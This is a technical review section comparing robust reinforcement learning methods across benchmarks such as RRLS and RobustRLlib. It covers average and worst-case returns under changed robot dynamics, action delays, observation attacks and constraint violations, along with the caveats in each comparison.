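### Average and worst-case return

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a narrower benchmark that covers only changed dynamics. Each simulated robot has up to three uncertain physical parameters. For example, the ant's torso mass is 0.33 in the nominal model and can range from 0.1 to 3. After training, each policy runs on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values. The table gives each method's average and lowest returns over the grid, averaged over ten training runs. All methods build on TD3.

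| Method | Ant, average | Ant, worst | Walker, average | Walker, worst | Half-cheetah, average | Half-cheetah, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 7501 | 20 | 4611 | 1318 | 6170 | 2211 |
| M2TD3 | 5577 | 2323 | 4311 | 2214 | 4001 | 2032 |
| RARL | 4651 | 960 | 2493 | 360 | 207 | −212 |
| TD3 alone | 2600 | −124 | 2965 | 114 | 2351 | −546 |
| Noisy-action adversary | 4198 | −745 | 1501 | 16 | 1389 | −819 |

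On the ant, domain randomisation had by far the best average, but its return in the worst model was close to zero. M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters it can find, had an average about a quarter lower and a much better worst case. On the half-cheetah, domain randomisation had the higher average and a slightly better worst case. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes, so training for the worst case helps little.

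Policies trained against the noisy-action adversary, one of two versions by Tessler and colleagues, had a lower worst-case return than unprotected TD3 on all five robots tested. Training with disturbed actions evidently did not make the policies robust to changes in mass.

The comparison somewhat favours M2TD3, because RRLS takes these parameter ranges from experiments by Tanabe and colleagues, who developed M2TD3. The lowest return on a grid only estimates the worst case, since the grid leaves out values between its points and parameters that change during an episode.

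An average over disturbances can hide a complete failure. A policy that scores 90 at seven gravity settings and 0 at the eighth averages 79, more than a policy that scores 70 at all eight. Some researchers therefore report a second measure. *UACER* (2025) reports the average return over a range of masses and frictions, and also the return against a new adversary trained on the finished policy. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the lowest return across three families of attack on observations, with attackers trained separately for each policy. Andam and colleagues report conditional value at risk, the average of the lowest few per cent of returns over many attacks. They recommend a small percentage where rare failures are unacceptable.

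### How RobustRLlib tests the methods

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released RobustRLlib, a library of 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones with a common set of tests. It includes RFQI, RORL, RAMBO, RARL, ATLA and domain randomisation, but not M2TD3 or any method designed for delay.

Chen and colleagues train each algorithm five times from different random starts, normally without any disturbance beyond those the method itself introduces. They then freeze the policy and run it for 20 episodes in each setting. Scores on the walking robots use D4RL's scale, from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. There are 273 disturbance settings in three groups:

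- **Main grid (220 settings).** Each setting changes one thing, at one of four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. The other tasks include mazes, driving and opening a door.
- **Separate disturbances (44 settings).** These compare noise, attacks, altered dynamics and delays on a hopper, with 22 settings for online methods and the same 22 for offline methods.
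- **Combined disturbances (nine settings).** These apply several disturbances together and also test the parts separately.

Of the 220 settings in the main grid, 212 change the dynamics and the other eight alter the agent's actions in mazes. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about robustness to noisy observations or delay.

### Gains over standard methods

Fourteen robust and six standard algorithms ran on the main grid. The robust group averaged 10.3 points more than the standard group at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe level, where both groups scored much lower.

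Part of this lead may come from the base algorithms. Many of the robust offline methods, for example, extend IQL, which is one of the better standard methods. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its base algorithm where the library contained it. The table gives the gain in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of method | Methods compared with their own base | Gain over own base | Gain of the whole type over the standard average |
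|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning method | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changes the simulator | RARL, domain randomisation | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning method | ATLA | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes the training data | RSC | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, learns a generative model | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

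RSC rewrites recorded experience to weaken misleading correlations, such as one between an object's colour and its position. The three methods in the last row train the policy on futures that a learned model generates.

The gains over the base algorithms were larger online than offline, although the intervals overlap and some rows contain only one method. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed dataset may contain little experience that resembles the disturbances, and that the conservative updates offline methods need may limit how robust a policy can become. Narrow data can seriously hurt performance. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024), offline policies trained on an expert's ant data had negative returns once adversarial changes to the actions reached a strength of 0.5.

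Unequal training also makes the online gains hard to interpret. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. Some of ATLA's advantage may therefore come from longer training, both here and in the 2021 comparisons with PPO and SA-PPO.

Domain randomisation had a different advantage on the walking robots. Its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%, so the mildest test level lay within its training range. A wider range might have helped at the severe levels, but *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that wider ranges also make learning harder, and that the best width depends on the task and the algorithm.

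RFQI, RORL and RAMBO are missing from the comparison with base algorithms because the library has no matching base for them, but the table allows a rough estimate for RFQI and RORL. The three IQL-based methods in the last row were 9.8 points above the standard average and 2.5 above IQL, so IQL was 7.3 points above the standard average. Offline ATLA gained 3.8 points over IQL, which puts it about 11 points above the standard average. Offline ATLA, RFQI and RORL share a row and together were only 2.9 points above that average, so RFQI and RORL must have averaged about 1 point below it. If RORL was the best offline method on this grid, RFQI was at least 13 points below the standard average. That would be a poor result for the method in the library that most directly applies the robust Bellman update, because the grid consists almost entirely of changed dynamics.

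### Results by kind of disturbance

In the separate tests on the hopper, SAC with domain randomisation led the online methods on changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which trains a policy with memory against false observations, led on observation errors and altered actions. No offline method led on every kind of disturbance.

A method's intended purpose therefore did not reliably predict its strengths. Domain randomisation had varied the physics during training but never added delay, and ATLA-SA's adversary had never changed an action. On the main grid, which mostly tested dynamics, the online methods that alter the simulator did only 0.1 points better than those that target false observations or misleading correlations.

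The base algorithm may explain some of this. Chen and colleagues found that algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on the walking robots than those that learn only from recent runs, such as PPO. Because the ranking uses the score under disturbance, a policy that scores high under normal conditions can lead even if the disturbance lowers its score more than its rivals' scores.

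The delays in these tests are short, at most one control step (8 milliseconds) for actions and two for observations. The observation tests include random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and MAD attacks of size 0.02 and 0.05. The MAD search works only on policies without memory, so ATLA-SA's lead may come mainly from the noise tests.

MAD can also greatly underestimate the harm from false observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, MAD reduced PPO's return on a walker only from 4620 to 4469, while the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 914. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, ATLA-SA scored 2814 on a hopper under MAD and 1772 under a learned attacker. A high score in RobustRLlib's observation tests therefore does not guarantee robustness to stronger attacks.

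### RORL under combined disturbances

For the combined tests, Chen and colleagues chose RORL as the strongest offline method and ATLA-SA as the strongest online one. They adapted the disturbances from earlier robotics projects. For the hopper, they altered the friction, mass and motor strength, applied occasional pushes, added motor noise, and delayed actions by one or two steps. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they altered the masses and joint damping, added sensor noise, made the control timing irregular, and moved the goal 25 cm from its usual place.

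Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. The next most harmful disturbance on the hopper was delay, which cut the score by about two-thirds. On the arm it was the moved goal, which cut the score by about a quarter. With all the disturbances combined, both methods fell below half of their normal scores. The combination was worse than any single disturbance, so scores on the hopper must have fallen below about a third of normal.

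How the changes rank by harm depends partly on the ranges chosen for them. The masses of the arm's links varied from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values, a far larger change than the 25 cm shift of the goal. A delay of at most 16 milliseconds was enough to make the hopper fall.

This result also bears on the argument that a smooth policy tolerates delay. RORL smooths its policy, but the hopper still lost most of its score under delay. Smoothing may have reduced the loss, but Chen and colleagues did not test RORL without it. The smoothing on the hopper was also weak, with a radius of 0.005, at most half the radius Yang and colleagues used when they prepared RORL for attacks.

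Two other settings make it hard to say how much of RORL's performance comes from its own design:

- **More training.** RORL trained for three million updates on the walking robots and the door, as in its original settings, while nine of the twelve offline algorithms trained for one million on every task. RAMBO had two million on the same tasks as RORL's longer runs, and RFQI had half a million with larger batches.
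- **An imitation term.** From update 20,000 onwards, RobustRLlib's version of RORL also trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. The original objective has no such term. Copying keeps the policy close to the data, which may improve its score for reasons unrelated to smoothing.

### A humanoid with delayed actions

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained each method three times and ran it for 128 episodes per setting. They measured return under unfamiliar physical conditions. In a separate test, they delayed the robot's actions by one to four control steps (20 to 80 milliseconds) and measured how often it stayed upright for 20 seconds.

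The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delay. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for keeping a robot within safety limits when its policy moves from a simulator to the real world, had the best survival rate. It trains in varied simulators and adds a penalty where their predictions of the next state disagree. In earlier tests on two real robots, it met the safety limits without further training.

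The differences in survival could reflect which methods trained with delay, so this test doesn't show that the disagreement penalty protects against it. The listed training range for the humanoid includes delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, so SPiDR may have trained with most of the delays in the test. PPO and one other method trained without any disturbance. The settings for PPO with domain randomisation on this robot list noisy observations and pushes, but no delay.

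A second task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, shows more clearly that return alone can miss constraint violations. PPO with domain randomisation matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6% under altered physics, but it exceeded the joint strain limit in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

### Vision-language-action robots

The last test in RobustRLlib used a single vision-language-action model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it to insert a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms, then applied eight disturbances one at a time. At the strongest settings, the model kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the camera image was blurred. Altering the brightness had almost no effect, even though it changed the image far more than blurring did.

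These figures measure how closely the simulated robot followed a recorded demonstration, not whether it inserted the battery. The test also involved no robust learning method, so it reveals the model's weak points but not how to fix them.

Delay matters more in larger benchmarks. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven vision-language-action models kept on average 48% of their normal success rate when their actions were delayed and 46% when the images had motion blur. None of the seven copes well with delay, under which they kept between 42% and 59%. The results under blur ranged from 2% to 69%, so some models already cope fairly well with it.

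Training on altered images does not make a model robust to delay or other faults that do not appear in the camera images. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested nine models with changes to the robot's hardware, including weaker motors, different control rates and noisy joint sensors. They found that models trained on visual disturbances were no better protected when a fault left the images unchanged.
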